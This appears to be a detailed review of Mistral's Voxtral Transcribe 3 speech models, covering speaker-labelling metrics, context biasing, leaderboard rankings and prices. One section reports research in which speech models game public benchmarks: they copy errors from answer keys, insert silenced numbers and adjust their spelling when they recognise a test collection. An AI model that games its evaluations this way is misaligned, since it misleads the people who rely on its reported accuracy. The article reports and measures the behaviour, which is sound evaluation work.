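"State of the art in diarization" is therefore a stronger claim than these results support. They show that Small has the best average of the seven on transcripts with speaker labels. For many customers this is the more useful result, since they are buying a transcript rather than a timeline of who spoke when.

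### Bringing time back in

Ordinary cpWER doesn't take timing into account. When von Neumann and colleagues randomly shifted the timestamps in a set of transcripts, the score stayed the same. If a system misses the word "the" in minute two and adds a "the" in minute 20, the scoring program may match them and count no error, even though the system got both moments wrong. There are many chances for this to happen in a long meeting full of common words.

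The team's solution, time-constrained cpWER (tcpWER), is a compromise between cpWER and DER. It works like cpWER, but two words can match only if they overlap in time or the gap between them is shorter than a fixed limit. The organizers of CHiME-8, a later competition in the same series, adopted tcpWER with a five-second limit, according to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025).

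The five-second limit allows for the many systems that give times only for whole segments. For these, the scoring program estimates when each word occurred by dividing the segment in proportion to the length of the words. Von Neumann and colleagues found in 2023 that these estimates could be off by about three seconds in typical recordings of read speech, and that results barely changed for limits between three and ten seconds. The wide limit also addresses Mistral's main complaint about DER, because differences of a few tenths of a second no longer affect the score.

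The time constraint can reveal serious faults. One system in the 2025 paper recognized the words and found the speech roughly correctly, but put words into the wrong segments. Its error rate was 38.2% without the constraint (cpWER) and 51.0% with it (tcpWER). The two measures usually differed by less than ten points, but less than one point separates Small, Mini and pyannote in Mistral's test, so a time constraint could easily change their order.

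Small and Mini output start and end times whenever diarization is on, so evaluators could score them by DER. The October chart shows only cpWER. Despite its faults, DER would also be useful because it measures speaker labels independently of word recognition. *An Investigation Into Various Approaches For Bengali Long-Form Speech Transcription* (2026) provides a figure for comparison, citing an official DER of 11.7% on AISHELL-4 for community-1, a pyannote pipeline.

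### Interruptions and large meetings

A system that allows only one speaker at a time, as simple clustering does, can't fully label overlapping speech. If two people talk at once for 10 seconds of a 100-second conversation with no silence, there are 110 seconds of speech to label. The system misses at least 10 of them, so its DER is at least 9%. *Target-Speaker Voice Activity Detection* (2020) calculated this kind of minimum for the dinner parties, where interruptions are common.

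*Anuvani-Diarization* (2026) explains that newer diarization models estimate separately whether each person is speaking, so they can mark two people as active at once. Some can handle only a fixed number of speakers, such as Sortformer, which is limited to four.

A decoder that writes one token at a time has to put simultaneous remarks one after the other, but it can show the overlap with timestamps, such as 10.0 to 13.0 seconds for the first remark and 12.2 to 12.9 for the interruption. To do this, it has to detect and transcribe both voices in the same audio, and Mistral said that the February model typically transcribed only one. The new Mini's lower cpWER could mean that it now catches more interruptions, since every missed word counts as an error, but it could also come entirely from other improvements.

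Mistral's test sets aren't the hardest available for telling speakers apart. *Balancing ASR and diarization in end-to-end LLMs for multi-talker speech recognition* reports that AISHELL-4 has far less overlapping speech than AliMeeting, another collection of meetings. Results on AliMeeting or the dinner-party recordings would be better evidence for meetings where people often talk over each other.

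Another risk in large meetings is that the model treats two similar voices as one person. In a six-person meeting where everyone speaks the same amount, this mistake would add 33 points to the cpWER, because one person's words, a sixth of the total, would count as missing under their own label and as extra under someone else's. Two people on a phone call are much easier to tell apart, so an average that includes phone calls may understate the error rate for a board meeting. These tests don't cover Small and Mini in meetings with more than eight participants.

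### What does 18% mean for meeting minutes?

At 150 words a minute, a half-hour meeting contains 4,500 words, so a cpWER of 18.4% would mean about 830 errors, or about one every two seconds. Many of these would be harmless, such as a missing "um" or a half-finished word. The total also overstates how many words are wrong, because each word under the wrong name usually counts as two errors. A meeting with good microphones and people who take turns should have a lower error rate than the average, which includes recordings from phone lines and a distant microphone.

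The transcript should therefore be good enough to find out what a meeting was about or to find where someone mentioned a supplier, but it isn't reliable enough to show who agreed to what. In the example, the system recognized every word but attributed B's objection to A, who now seems to say "we ship on monday, no". Someone writing minutes from that transcript could easily get the decision wrong.

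Von Neumann and colleagues note that speaker errors matter less in live captions, because viewers can often see or hear who is talking. They matter more in meeting minutes, because someone reading those a month later can't see or hear the speakers. Listening again to the passages that contain decisions, deadlines and objections is a sensible precaution that takes a few minutes, and the rest of the transcript can be left as it is.

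## Does it get names, numbers and technical terms right?

Mistral says that Small and Mini recognize technical terms better when the user supplies them in advance, and that starting from a larger text model helps with medicines, places and well-known people. Both claims are plausible, but neither method helps much with phone numbers and account codes. Word error rate can't show how well the models transcribe names, numbers or technical terms, because it counts a wrong drug name the same as a wrong "the".

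### Equal error rates, unequal mistakes

The company Besimple AI built Voice Code Bench to test how well transcripts preserve details that other software has to act on. The test consists of 300 English workplace recordings with 1,482 marked values, such as phone numbers, file paths and the options that programmers type after a command. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, give results for two open models, Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3:

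| Model | WER | Values preserved | Values lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | About 10% | 87.31% | 188 |
| Parakeet | About 10% | 78.81% | 314 |

Whisper and Parakeet have nearly the same WER, but Parakeet lost two thirds more values. Each recording contains about five values. If the errors fell at random, Whisper would get all five right in about half of the recordings, and Parakeet in 30%. The real shares are probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings.

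A simple text comparison would mark "dash dash dry run" as wrong when the correct value is `--dry-run`, so the leaderboard uses a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to judge whether the exact value can be recovered from the transcript. The judge can make mistakes, but its weights and the scoring code are public, so anyone can repeat the test. Zhong and Bezzam give no score for Voxtral. The gap between the other two models is a good reason not to infer Small's accuracy on such values from its low WER.

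### Supplying the terms in advance

Context biasing is Mistral's main way to reduce errors in names and technical terms. A clinic could supply the names of its doctors and the drugs they prescribe, or a sentence about the conversation, and Mistral's service places this text between the audio and the transcript. The model's weights don't change, so the clinic can use a different list for every recording. When version 2 came out, Mistral's Pierre Stock told VentureBeat that users only need a text list. The alternative, fine-tuning, means training the model further on examples that contain the terms.

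Older systems mostly change the scores of listed words while the recognizer is choosing what to write. Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Earnings-22*, call this keyword boosting, and use "keyword prompting" for methods that give the model the terms as text. A simple form of boosting scores each possible transcript $y$ of a recording $x$ as

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) + \lambda\, n(y)$$

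where $n(y)$ is the number of listed terms in the transcript and $\lambda$ is the bonus for each one. Suppose a customer asks for "hydrocortisone", but the recognizer gives that word a probability of 20% and "hydrocodone", an opioid painkiller, 60%. The scores are −1.6 and −0.5, so the recognizer writes "hydrocodone". If "hydrocortisone" is on the list and the bonus is 1.5, its score rises to −0.1 and it wins. But if the customer really did say "hydrocodone", the same bonus turns a correct transcript into a wrong one.

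Some services let developers set the size of the bonus. Google is one of them, and in its documentation it acknowledges the risk of false matches, according to *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026). Voxtral's `context_bias` setting takes only text, so developers can't adjust how much weight the decoder gives the terms. The decoder learned that weighting during training.

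The decoder can use the meaning of the text it is given as well as the exact words. For example, the sentence "The caller has a skin condition" could make "hydrocortisone" more likely even though it doesn't contain that word, which simple boosting can't do. AssemblyAI also accepts both free text and a list of terms.

#### What changed from version 2

Mistral's *Offline Transcription* guide joins most longer phrases with underscores in its code example for version 2, as in `affordable_health_care`. Version 3 also accepts ordinary sentences.

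The older version's limit of 100 items seems to remain. LiveKit's *Mistral STT plugin guide* gives it for the version 3 models and says the setting also works with Realtime 3. A hundred terms of five tokens each would use 500 tokens of Mini's context, less than a minute of audio uses, so a normal vocabulary list leaves plenty of room for the recording. Long passages of free text could use much more.

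Developers can't change Realtime 3's list once the audio has started. If a voice agent learns the caller's name and wants to add it, LiveKit's software has to reconnect, which discards any text that isn't final yet. (The same guide shows that Realtime 3 can label speakers after all, although Mistral's overview table doesn't list the feature. It can't do so while its built-in turn detection is on.)

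### What does better recall show?

Mistral describes the benefit of context biasing as better recall, both in its October announcement and in the December post. Recall is the share of spoken terms that the model writes correctly. Precision, which matters just as much here, is the share of the terms it writes that someone actually said:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct terms}}{\text{correct terms} + \text{missed terms}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct terms}}{\text{correct terms} + \text{false terms}}$$

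Suppose a clinic supplies 20 drug names, and the speakers mention ten of them once each. The model writes nine of those ten correctly but also writes three names from the list that nobody said. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%. A model that wrote drug names at every opportunity could have even higher recall, but its transcripts would be useless.

Higher recall therefore shows that the model finds more of the supplied terms, but not that the whole transcript is more accurate. To judge that, a customer would also need to know the precision, ideally measured on recordings in which most of the listed terms are never spoken.

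### Terms that nobody said

When a system inserts listed terms that nobody said, researchers call it over-biasing. Durmus and colleagues tested for it with 15-second clips from earnings calls, where company executives present results to investors. The 630 test clips contain 1,259 mentions of people, companies and products. The team gave each system no list, a list of only the names in the clip, or a list of names from the whole call, which lasted about an hour.

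The researchers, who work for Argmax, tested six systems. None is from Mistral, but four take the terms as text, as Voxtral does. Argmax makes one of the other two. Lists of terms improved every system's F-score, a measure that combines precision and recall. WER changed less, and it got worse for OpenAI's system. The longer lists mainly lowered precision, because they contained many names that nobody said in the clip.

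Some of the mistakes were serious. In one clip, a speaker says "Good morning Johan". Without a list, Argmax's system wrote "Yoran", which a reader might recognize as a misspelling. With the list, it wrote "Julien", the name of someone else on the call. When given the company name "Sify", Whisper repeated it more than a dozen times and left out the rest of the sentence. When given a list of three names, OpenAI's system transcribed an English clip in Swedish.

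WER can also barely change when more names are transcribed correctly, because names make up so few of the words. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, a study of oral-history recordings, reports that supplying context made no detectable difference to WER. The context may not have helped, or it may have corrected a few important names and changed nothing else.

#### How long should the list be?

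Long lists can cause trouble for models that, like Voxtral, use a language model to write the transcript. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) tested one on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and *LaSR* (2026) tested another on speech with technical terms. The two studies measure errors on terms differently, so the percentages are comparable only within each study:

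| Study | Terms on the list | Error rate on terms (%) | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* | 100 | 8.84 | 2.42 |
| *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* | 500 | 10.83 | 5.99 |
| *LaSR* | None | 20.37 | 6.25 |
| *LaSR* | 1,000 | 15.35 | 5.81 |
| *LaSR* | 2,000 | 16.23 | 9.33 |

On the audiobooks, most of the added errors were in ordinary words that weren't on the list, whose error rate rose from 1.60% to 5.25%. In *LaSR*, a list of 1,000 terms improved accuracy on both the terms and the overall transcript, while a list of 2,000 still helped with the terms but made the overall transcript much worse.

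*How to Recognize New Words* (2026) found similar problems in three other models of this kind, including Qwen3-ASR. As the researchers added terms that nobody said to the list, errors on the listed words that speakers did say rose by 39% to 570%. The order of the list also affected the results. The three models did well on read speech, but a dedicated biasing method built on Whisper beat them all on other speech.

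These weaknesses aren't inevitable. The model Phi-4-Multimodal had trouble with long lists, which *RLBR* (2026) attributes to a lack of suitable training examples. Extra training with long lists improved it considerably. *SLAM-LLM* (2026) reports that its system, which also uses a language model, clearly beat older neural methods with lists of 1,000 words. The system first filters the list, so the language model receives only the terms most likely to be relevant.

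Voxtral's training format includes a place for bias terms, so Mistral has presumably trained the models to use them. The limit of 100 items also rules out the very long lists that did the most damage in these studies. It still makes sense to leave out terms that are unlikely to come up. A clinic that knows which doctor is on a call could supply that doctor's name and the patient's medicines, rather than the names of all its staff and its 50 most common drugs.

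### Why does a larger text model help?

Small started from a much larger text model than Mini. One way to see why this should help with names is to split the probability of a transcript into two factors:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{sound}) \propto P(\text{sound} \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{text})$$

A well-trained decoder should behave roughly as if it weighed two factors, how well the text fits the sound and how likely the text is without the sound, though it doesn't calculate them separately. A larger text model can improve the estimate of how likely the text is, because it has usually learned more of the names that were rare in its training text, along with their spelling and the subjects they go with.

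Suppose a patient on a bad phone line says "I take Celebrex for my arthritis", but the muffled sound fits "Cerebyx", a seizure drug, twice as well. A model trained on enough text about both drugs might assign Celebrex 20 times the probability of Cerebyx in a sentence about arthritis, which makes Celebrex ten times as likely overall. A model that has barely encountered either name in training has to rely on the sound, and might write "Cerebyx" or something like "Sarah Bix".

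The same knowledge can also cause errors. If a doctor dictates that a patient with arthritis received Cerebyx in hospital, and the recording is just as unclear, the model may write "Celebrex". A proofreader is less likely to notice this than "Sarah Bix", because Celebrex is a real drug, correctly spelled, and the sentence makes sense. Models can even write likely words where there is no speech, and some fill in numbers that testers have silenced in the recording.

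A larger text model's advantage could be important even if it hardly affects WER. On FLEURS, Small makes only half an error fewer per 100 words than Mini. If two in every 100 words were names, the whole difference could come from a quarter of the names, which Small got right and Mini got wrong. The average doesn't show whether this happened, so anyone choosing between the two models would need to count errors in names separately to find out.

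A larger text model doesn't help with names that weren't in its training text, such as a new receptionist's surname or an unreleased product, so those are the best candidates for the bias list. Small may not need the list for well-known drugs and cities, while Mini might benefit more from it.

### Phone numbers and account codes

Numbers are harder to fix. Soniox, which sells speech recognition, says in its guide *Custom vocabulary and context biasing* that context biasing "barely" helps with phone numbers and IDs, because the difficulty lies in formatting digits and symbols, not in recognizing rare words. A business also usually doesn't know in advance which number a caller will read out, so it can't add that number to the context biasing list.

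General knowledge doesn't help much either. After "I take it for my", some words are far more likely than others, but after "4420 11" almost any digit could follow, so the decoder has to rely on the sound. On a phone line, "five" and "nine" can be hard to tell apart. Dates and prices are somewhat easier because many values make no sense, such as the 45th of March.

A voice agent can catch many of these errors by reading the number back to the caller before acting on it. A clinic's agent should also check that a letter belongs to the caller before reading it aloud.

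## Do independent tests support the claim to be state of the art?

Independent tests support the weaker claim that Small is one of the best models for English. Small shares fifth place in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with 2.1 errors per 100 words to the leader's 1.7. The ranking covers only English, so it doesn't test Mistral's claim about more than 50 languages.

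### How Artificial Analysis measures accuracy

The company sends the same audio to every provider's service and calculates the word error rate of what comes back. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes three sets of English recordings, about eight hours in total:

| Test set | Content | Recordings | Total length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Requests and commands of the kind people give voice agents | 469, each 8 to 109 seconds | 250 minutes | 50% |
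| VoxPopuli | Speeches in the European Parliament | 628, each 5 to 38 seconds | 119 minutes | 25% |
| Earnings22 | Companies' calls with investors | 6, each 14 to 22 minutes | 115 minutes | 25% |

The index, called AA-WER, is the weighted average of a model's error rates on the three sets:

$$\text{AA-WER} = 0.5\,W_{\text{AgentTalk}} + 0.25\,W_{\text{VoxPopuli}} + 0.25\,W_{\text{Earnings22}}$$

For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in February that ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had error rates of 1.6% on AgentTalk, 1.8% on VoxPopuli and 4.1% on Earnings22. Weighted at 50%, 25% and 25%, these contribute 0.8, 0.45 and 1.03 percentage points to a total of about 2.3%. The earnings calls account for almost half of that total, despite having a quarter of the weight.

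AgentTalk is private, so developers can't train on it. It resembles the work Mistral advertises. In one sample, a caller starts reading an account code, says "excuse me" and corrects it, much like the caller in Mistral's demonstration. The other two sets are public, but Artificial Analysis corrected their transcripts by hand. It also extended Whisper's English normalizer so "7:00pm" and "7pm" count as equal, while a wrong character in a code such as "F-150" still counts as an error.

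These precautions make AA-WER better evidence than a score on an ordinary public test. Its main weakness is that the Earnings22 part has only six calls. Each call makes up about 4% of the index, so if a model does ten percentage points worse on one call, its overall score gets worse by 0.4 points, which is as large as the gap between Small and the leader.

### Where Small ranks

These are the scores of some of the almost 70 entries in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* on 24 November 2026. The last column shows whether Mistral included the model in its multilingual comparison.

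| Model | Company | AA-WER (%) | Compared by Mistral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | Alibaba | 1.7 | No |
| Scribe v3 | ElevenLabs | 1.9 | No |
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | Microsoft | 2.0 | Yes |
| Xing-Audio4.0-ASR-Preview | China Telecom | 2.0 | No |
| **Voxtral Small Transcribe 3** | Mistral | 2.1 | Yes |
| Zoom Scribe V2.1 Pro | Zoom | 2.1 | No |
| **Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3** | Mistral | 2.2 | Yes |
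| Scribe v2 | ElevenLabs | 2.2 | Yes |
| StepAudio 3 ASR | StepFun | 2.5 | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Google | 2.6 | Yes |
| GPT Transcribe | OpenAI | 3.3 | Yes |
| Whisper large-v3 | OpenAI | 4.1 to 10.1 | Yes |

Independent tests put Small and the rivals Mistral chose in nearly the same order as Mistral's December post did. Small beats Scribe v2, Gemini, GPT Transcribe and Whisper, and is nearly level with Microsoft's model. The claim to be state of the art looks weaker because three models that Mistral left out score better than Small, and a fourth ties with it.

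Mistral may have had good reasons for some of these omissions. Its average covers only languages that every model in the comparison supports, so adding a model with few languages would have shrunk the test. Leaving out Scribe v3 is harder to explain, because it was in Artificial Analysis' table by 17 November, two weeks before Mistral published a comparison with Scribe v2.

Including Scribe v3 might not have changed Mistral's result, though. In English, the new Scribe makes about 14% fewer errors than the old one. A similar improvement on FLEURS, the multilingual test Mistral used, would lower Scribe's average error rate from 4.9% to about 4.2%, still slightly above Small's 4.0%. This is a rough estimate, since a new version can improve much more in some languages than in others.

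#### A ranking that changes every few weeks

Artificial Analysis' *音声文字起こしAIモデル・プロバイダーランキング*, the Japanese version of the table, ranked Small joint fourth on 17 November. Small dropped a place within a week because China Telecom's model joined the list. It may have started in about third place in October, if Scribe v3 was not yet in the ranking.

Google's model has dropped further. It ranked fifth in August with an error rate of 2.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER with 2.6% error rate* (2026). Three months later it ranked thirteenth with the same error rate.

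StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR took first place in September with a score of 1.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026), which quotes a post by Artificial Analysis. By mid-November its score was 2.5%. The index has had the same version number since May, so a new scoring method is unlikely to explain the change. Artificial Analysis may have retested the model, or StepFun may have changed the service. If the September score still stood, Small would rank one place lower.

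#### Is a tenth of a point a real difference?

Independent tests probably don't support the claim. Eight hours of speech at 150 words a minute is about 72,000 words. If errors were independent, a score near 2% would have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.1 points. Errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings, which widens the margin, although testing every model on the same audio reduces the effect of chance on the comparison. Small trails Microsoft and leads Scribe v2 by too little to rely on either difference. Its 0.4-point deficit to Alibaba's model is more likely to be real.

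Scoring rules can also shift results by this much. In February, Mistral's first Voxtral Small was third with 3.0% and Scribe v2 led with 2.3%, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. The same models now score 2.8% and 2.2%, probably mainly because Artificial Analysis made its normalizer more lenient in April and May.

The way a company runs a model can affect its error rate even more. Whisper large-v3 has an error rate of 4.1% on one hosting service, 4.5% on another and 10.1% on a third, although all three nominally run the same model. A poor result for an open model may therefore be due to the host rather than the model.

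#### Progress since the previous version

The improvement over Mistral's earlier models is much larger than these margins. Mini makes 39% fewer errors than the previous Mini, which has an error rate of 3.6%. Small makes 25% fewer errors than the Voxtral Small of 2025. On English audio of this kind, the new Mini is almost as accurate as Small, so customers gain little from the larger model.

Mini is also faster than Small. At the speeds Artificial Analysis measured in late November, transcribing an hour of audio takes about 43 seconds with Mini and 74 with Small, including network time. Speeds vary with how busy the service is, and a week earlier the same hour would have taken 65 seconds with Mini.

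Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 needs less than six seconds to transcribe an hour of audio on one hosting service, but its error rate is 4.5%. Srivastav and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their English tests. Models that used a language model to generate text were the most accurate on average, while models with simpler decoders, like Parakeet, were much faster. Microsoft's model is an exception, since it would transcribe the hour in about 11 seconds with slightly fewer errors than Small.

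### What reviewers made of the claims

The French site Le Recul compared Mistral's October announcement with the company's own charts and with Artificial Analysis' figures. Its review of 28 October says that the technical progress is real and that an independent measure confirms it. But it also says that several of the first places are less clear than Mistral suggested, and that the full charts don't support some of them.

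Small tied with Microsoft's model across languages and narrowly beat pyannoteAI on transcripts with speaker labels. Both results fit this criticism, which is about how Mistral described its scores, not whether they are correct. The review includes no new tests of the models' accuracy.

User opinions add very little so far. GYIBB's *Mistral Voxtral 3 Review (2026)*, a digest of about 20 online comments, gives Voxtral 3 a score of 4.0 out of 10 and labels its own confidence as low. It dates from two days after launch, and several complaints are about the closed weights, the confusing model names or the voice that reads text aloud. One commenter considered the live transcription competitive with an Nvidia model, but the review doesn't measure how many words Small or Mini gets wrong.

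### Live speech and speaker labels

Artificial Analysis tests live models separately. It plays audio to each service in real time and uses a separate detector to decide when the speech has ended. It then tells the service to finish, if the service allows this, and scores both the first provisional transcript after that moment and the final one.

In the June results from Artificial Analysis (2026), Mistral's live model from February had an error rate of 9.6% on provisional transcripts and 5.3% on final ones. Scribe v2 Realtime had 3.6% on both. The Voxtral model's rate probably drops so much because its built-in delay leaves it with several words still to write when the speaker stops. A voice agent that acted on the provisional text would often miss the end of the sentence.

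Those results predate Realtime 3, which would have to make about a third fewer errors than the February model to match Scribe's score. Google has also entered this market since June. Its Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live had an error rate of 4.0% in August and produced the transcript 0.4 seconds after speech ended.

For recordings with several speakers, Artificial Analysis now has a diarization index based on the word diarization error rate (WDER):

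$$\text{WDER} = \frac{\text{words given to the wrong speaker} + \text{words during which the system marks nobody as speaking}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}$$

In the earlier example, where the system attributed speaker B's "no" to speaker A, one word in six was under the wrong name, so the WDER is 17%. The cpWER was 33% because it counted the same mistake twice. More importantly, WDER is based on the speaker the system assigns at the time of each word, so a misheard word under the right name shouldn't count against it. WDER is therefore a more direct measure of how well a system separates voices.

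The company agrees with Mistral's main objection to the traditional diarization error rate. It says the rate mostly measures how accurately services like these time words.

The test consists of 97 English conversations, and the services don't receive the number of speakers in advance. Conversations with two people, three or four people, and five to eight people each make up a third of the index. Large groups therefore count for more than in Mistral's average, where phone calls between two people make up two fifths. But no conversation lasts much longer than nine minutes, so the index is weak evidence about hour-long meetings.

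### How a model can do too well on a public test

A model can improve its score on a public test without getting better at transcription. Developers may train on the test recordings by accident, or on others from the same source, and the model then learns habits that help only on that test. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, researchers at the voice company Hume AI and at Hugging Face, looked for such habits in 11 open models using three probes, which they describe in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*.

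#### Copying mistakes in the answer key

VoxPopuli's official transcripts contain many errors. The researchers used several models whose transcripts closely match the audio to flag every place where all the models disagreed with the official text. This flagged 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. People then checked a sample.

In one clip, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the official transcript leaves out "Thank you". Six of the 11 models left it out too. The researchers then had synthetic voices speak the full sentence:

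| Recording | Models that left out "Thank you" |
|---|---|
| Original clip | 6 of 11 |
| Copy of the same speaker's voice | 5 of 11 |
| Copy of a parliamentary speaker from after all the models' training | 1 of 11 |
| Generic synthetic voice | 0 of 11 |

The words were the same each time, so the models must have responded to something else in the audio, such as the acoustics of the parliament. All 11 could recognize "Thank you", but six had apparently learned that transcripts of recordings like this one tend to omit it.

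Across VoxPopuli, the models that behaved this way copied 18 to 30% of the errors in the official transcripts. The potential benefit is large compared with the gaps at the top of most rankings. If 3% of the words in the official transcripts are wrong, a model that transcribes everything correctly still gets an error rate of about 3%. Copying 30% of those mistakes would lower its error rate by 0.9 points, which is more than the gap between Alibaba's leading model and any of the next eleven in Artificial Analysis' table.

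The 2025 Voxtral Mini was one of the five models that wrote "Thank you" for the original clip. There is also some evidence that the larger 2025 Voxtral Small did not often copy errors from the official transcripts. Its error rate was only 1.8% on Artificial Analysis' corrected version of VoxPopuli, which restores the "Thank you" missing from this sentence. Copying official errors raises the error rate on that version, so a model that did it often would have been unlikely to score so well.

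#### Writing numbers that nobody can hear

In the second probe, the researchers silenced spoken numbers in the recordings. A model that only transcribed what it heard would leave a gap. On LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, some of the top-scoring models filled in the exact missing number about 30 to 40% of the time.

In one VoxPopuli clip about the "2011 draft budget", the year was silenced in the audio, but one of the 11 models still wrote "2011". Elsewhere in the clip, Voxtral Mini correctly wrote "1,600" where the speaker says "one thousand six hundred amendments", although the official transcript has "1".

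A single case can't show whether the model had memorized the speech or predicted the year from the rest of the sentence. But several models filled in fewer numbers when the researchers used recent parliamentary speeches or new audiobook narrators, so prediction from the surrounding words can't explain the whole effect.

The example is worrying for users whichever explanation is right. If a cough covers the year in a contract discussion, a transcript with a plausible invented year is worse than one with a gap, because readers won't know to check it.

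#### Switching spelling to suit the test

The third probe uses words with two spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli abbreviates "Mr", while LibriSpeech spells out "Mister". A model that always used one form would match only one collection, and a model that picked at random would be right about half the time. Some models matched the collection's spelling about 90% of the time, which suggests that they recognized the collection from the audio.

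Normalizers often remove such differences before scoring, so the switching itself may bring a model little benefit. The switching still matters because a model that can recognize a test from its sound can also adapt to that test in ways that do affect the score. The researchers changed whether a model switched by changing the surrounding audio. Adding ordinary conversation to a VoxPopuli clip could make a model transcribe it faithfully again, while adding VoxPopuli audio to other recordings could make a model transcribe them less faithfully.

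#### Does this apply to version 3?

The researchers did not test any version 3 model. The 2025 Voxtral Mini's results are mildly reassuring about Mistral's earlier methods, but Mistral has since changed the text models, the training phases and probably much of the data. The study also covers only two English collections, while Mistral's main evidence comes from FLEURS.

Outsiders could still run the three probes on version 3, because the scripts are public and the probes require only audio and transcripts, not the model's weights. For FLEURS, someone could silence a number in each of a few hundred sentences, do the same with newly recorded sentences of the same kind, and compare how often Small restores the number in each set. A large difference would suggest that the FLEURS scores overstate Small's accuracy.

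### The Open ASR Leaderboard's private recordings

Another way to prevent such tuning is to keep the test secret. Hugging Face runs the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognition models, and added 11 private English test sets to it in May. The sets contain about 30 hours of audio from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). They include scripted and conversational speech, with American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents.

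Because the sets are varied, they can test some of what FLEURS leaves out, including unscripted speech and English accents other than American. Developers receive only averages, such as "conversational" or "non-American", rather than a score for each set, which makes it harder for them to work out which recordings they need to improve on.

The private sets aren't completely safe from tuning. Appen and DataoceanAI also sell training data to companies that build speech models. Hugging Face asked them not to sell these recordings, but a customer could still buy similar ones from the same supplier. When a speech researcher raised this concern in the comments on the announcement, Hugging Face replied that this was why it left the private sets out of the default average.

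The default ranking therefore still depends on public recordings. Readers looking up a Voxtral model there can switch on the private sets to see how far its rank changes. The leaderboard's new "Benchmark fitting" tab shows results from the probes for copied errors and switched spellings.

The announcement came out five months before version 3, so it contains no evidence about Small or Mini. To add a model, a developer submits its public results, and Hugging Face checks them and runs the private tests itself. A good result from this process would be stronger evidence of Mistral's English accuracy than another chart from the company.

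Mistral also has a connection to the leaderboard, because one of its researchers co-authored the paper by Srivastav and colleagues that describes it. This isn't much reason to distrust the ranking, because the evaluation code is public and anyone can repeat the tests on the public recordings.

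## What does it cost, and who can run it?

Small costs $0.004 per minute of audio, or 24 cents an hour, and Realtime 3 costs twice as much. Anyone with a Mistral account can send audio to the models through the company's API, the interface that programs use to reach its servers. Anyone who wants to run the models on other hardware needs an agreement with Mistral. API customers who need Mistral to discard recordings as soon as it has transcribed them will probably have to wait until the preview ends.

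### Prices

Cornelißen lists the launch prices as $0.0035 a minute for Mini, $0.004 for Small and $0.008 for Realtime 3. Mini's current price is uncertain because Mistral gave $0.0035 in its October announcement but $0.003 in the December post. Mistral may have cut the price or repeated that of the previous Mini, which is also $0.003. The higher figure is safer for budgeting.

Three days after the launch, Mistral's *Pricing* page still listed only the earlier Voxtral models. Live transcription costs a third more in version 3 than the page lists for version 2. The first Voxtral Small costs the same per minute of audio as the new one, but Mistral also charges for the text that the older model produces. At the speaking pace of the Obama address, this adds about 2% to the cost.

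Rivals appear to charge more. OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, lists OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper at $0.006 a minute (*OpenAI: Whisper 1*, 2026). *Mistral AI Launches Voxtral Transcribe 2 With Sub-200ms Latency* (Bishop, 2026) put the price of Transcribe 2 at roughly a fifth of what ElevenLabs charged for Scribe v2, which implies that Scribe v2 cost about $0.015 a minute. That estimate is rough and dates from February, and ElevenLabs has since released Scribe v3.

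Suppose a call center transcribes 1,000 hours of audio a month, which is 60,000 minutes:

| Model | Price per minute | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | $0.003 or $0.0035 | $180 or $210 |
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | $0.004 | $240 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3 | $0.008 | $480 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 | $0.003 | $180 |
| Voxtral Realtime (February) | $0.006 | $360 |
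| Whisper, hosted by OpenAI | $0.006 | $360 |
| Scribe v2, estimate for February | About $0.015 | About $900 |

Small costs this customer $30 to $60 a month more than Mini. On FLEURS, Small makes about 0.5 fewer errors per 100 words. At that rate, it would make about 45,000 fewer errors in 1,000 hours of speech, which is nine million words at 150 words a minute. Correcting even a small fraction of those errors by hand would cost more than $60, so price is rarely a good reason to choose Mini.

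Live captions can cost more than the table shows. Running a slow session alongside a fast one to correct it doubles the bill to $960. Showing live captions and then sending the same recording to Small for a better final transcript costs $720.

A complete voice agent costs much more than transcription alone. Cornelißen gives a price of $0.04 a minute with Mistral Small 4 as the language model and $0.08 with a larger one, so 1,000 hours of calls would cost $2,400 or $4,800. Live transcription at its list price would make up a fifth of the cheaper rate.

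Mistral also offers a 50% discount for batch processing, in which a customer submits many jobs at once and waits for the results. In its pricing FAQ, the company describes the discount while explaining token-priced models, then says that speech models are priced by the minute, so it is unclear whether the discount applies to Voxtral 3. If it does, Small would cost $120 for the 1,000 hours.

### The end of open weights

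Mistral released both main Voxtral models of July 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license, as Willison reported. This license lets anyone run, change and redistribute a model for free, including in commercial products. The live model from February 2026 has the same license.

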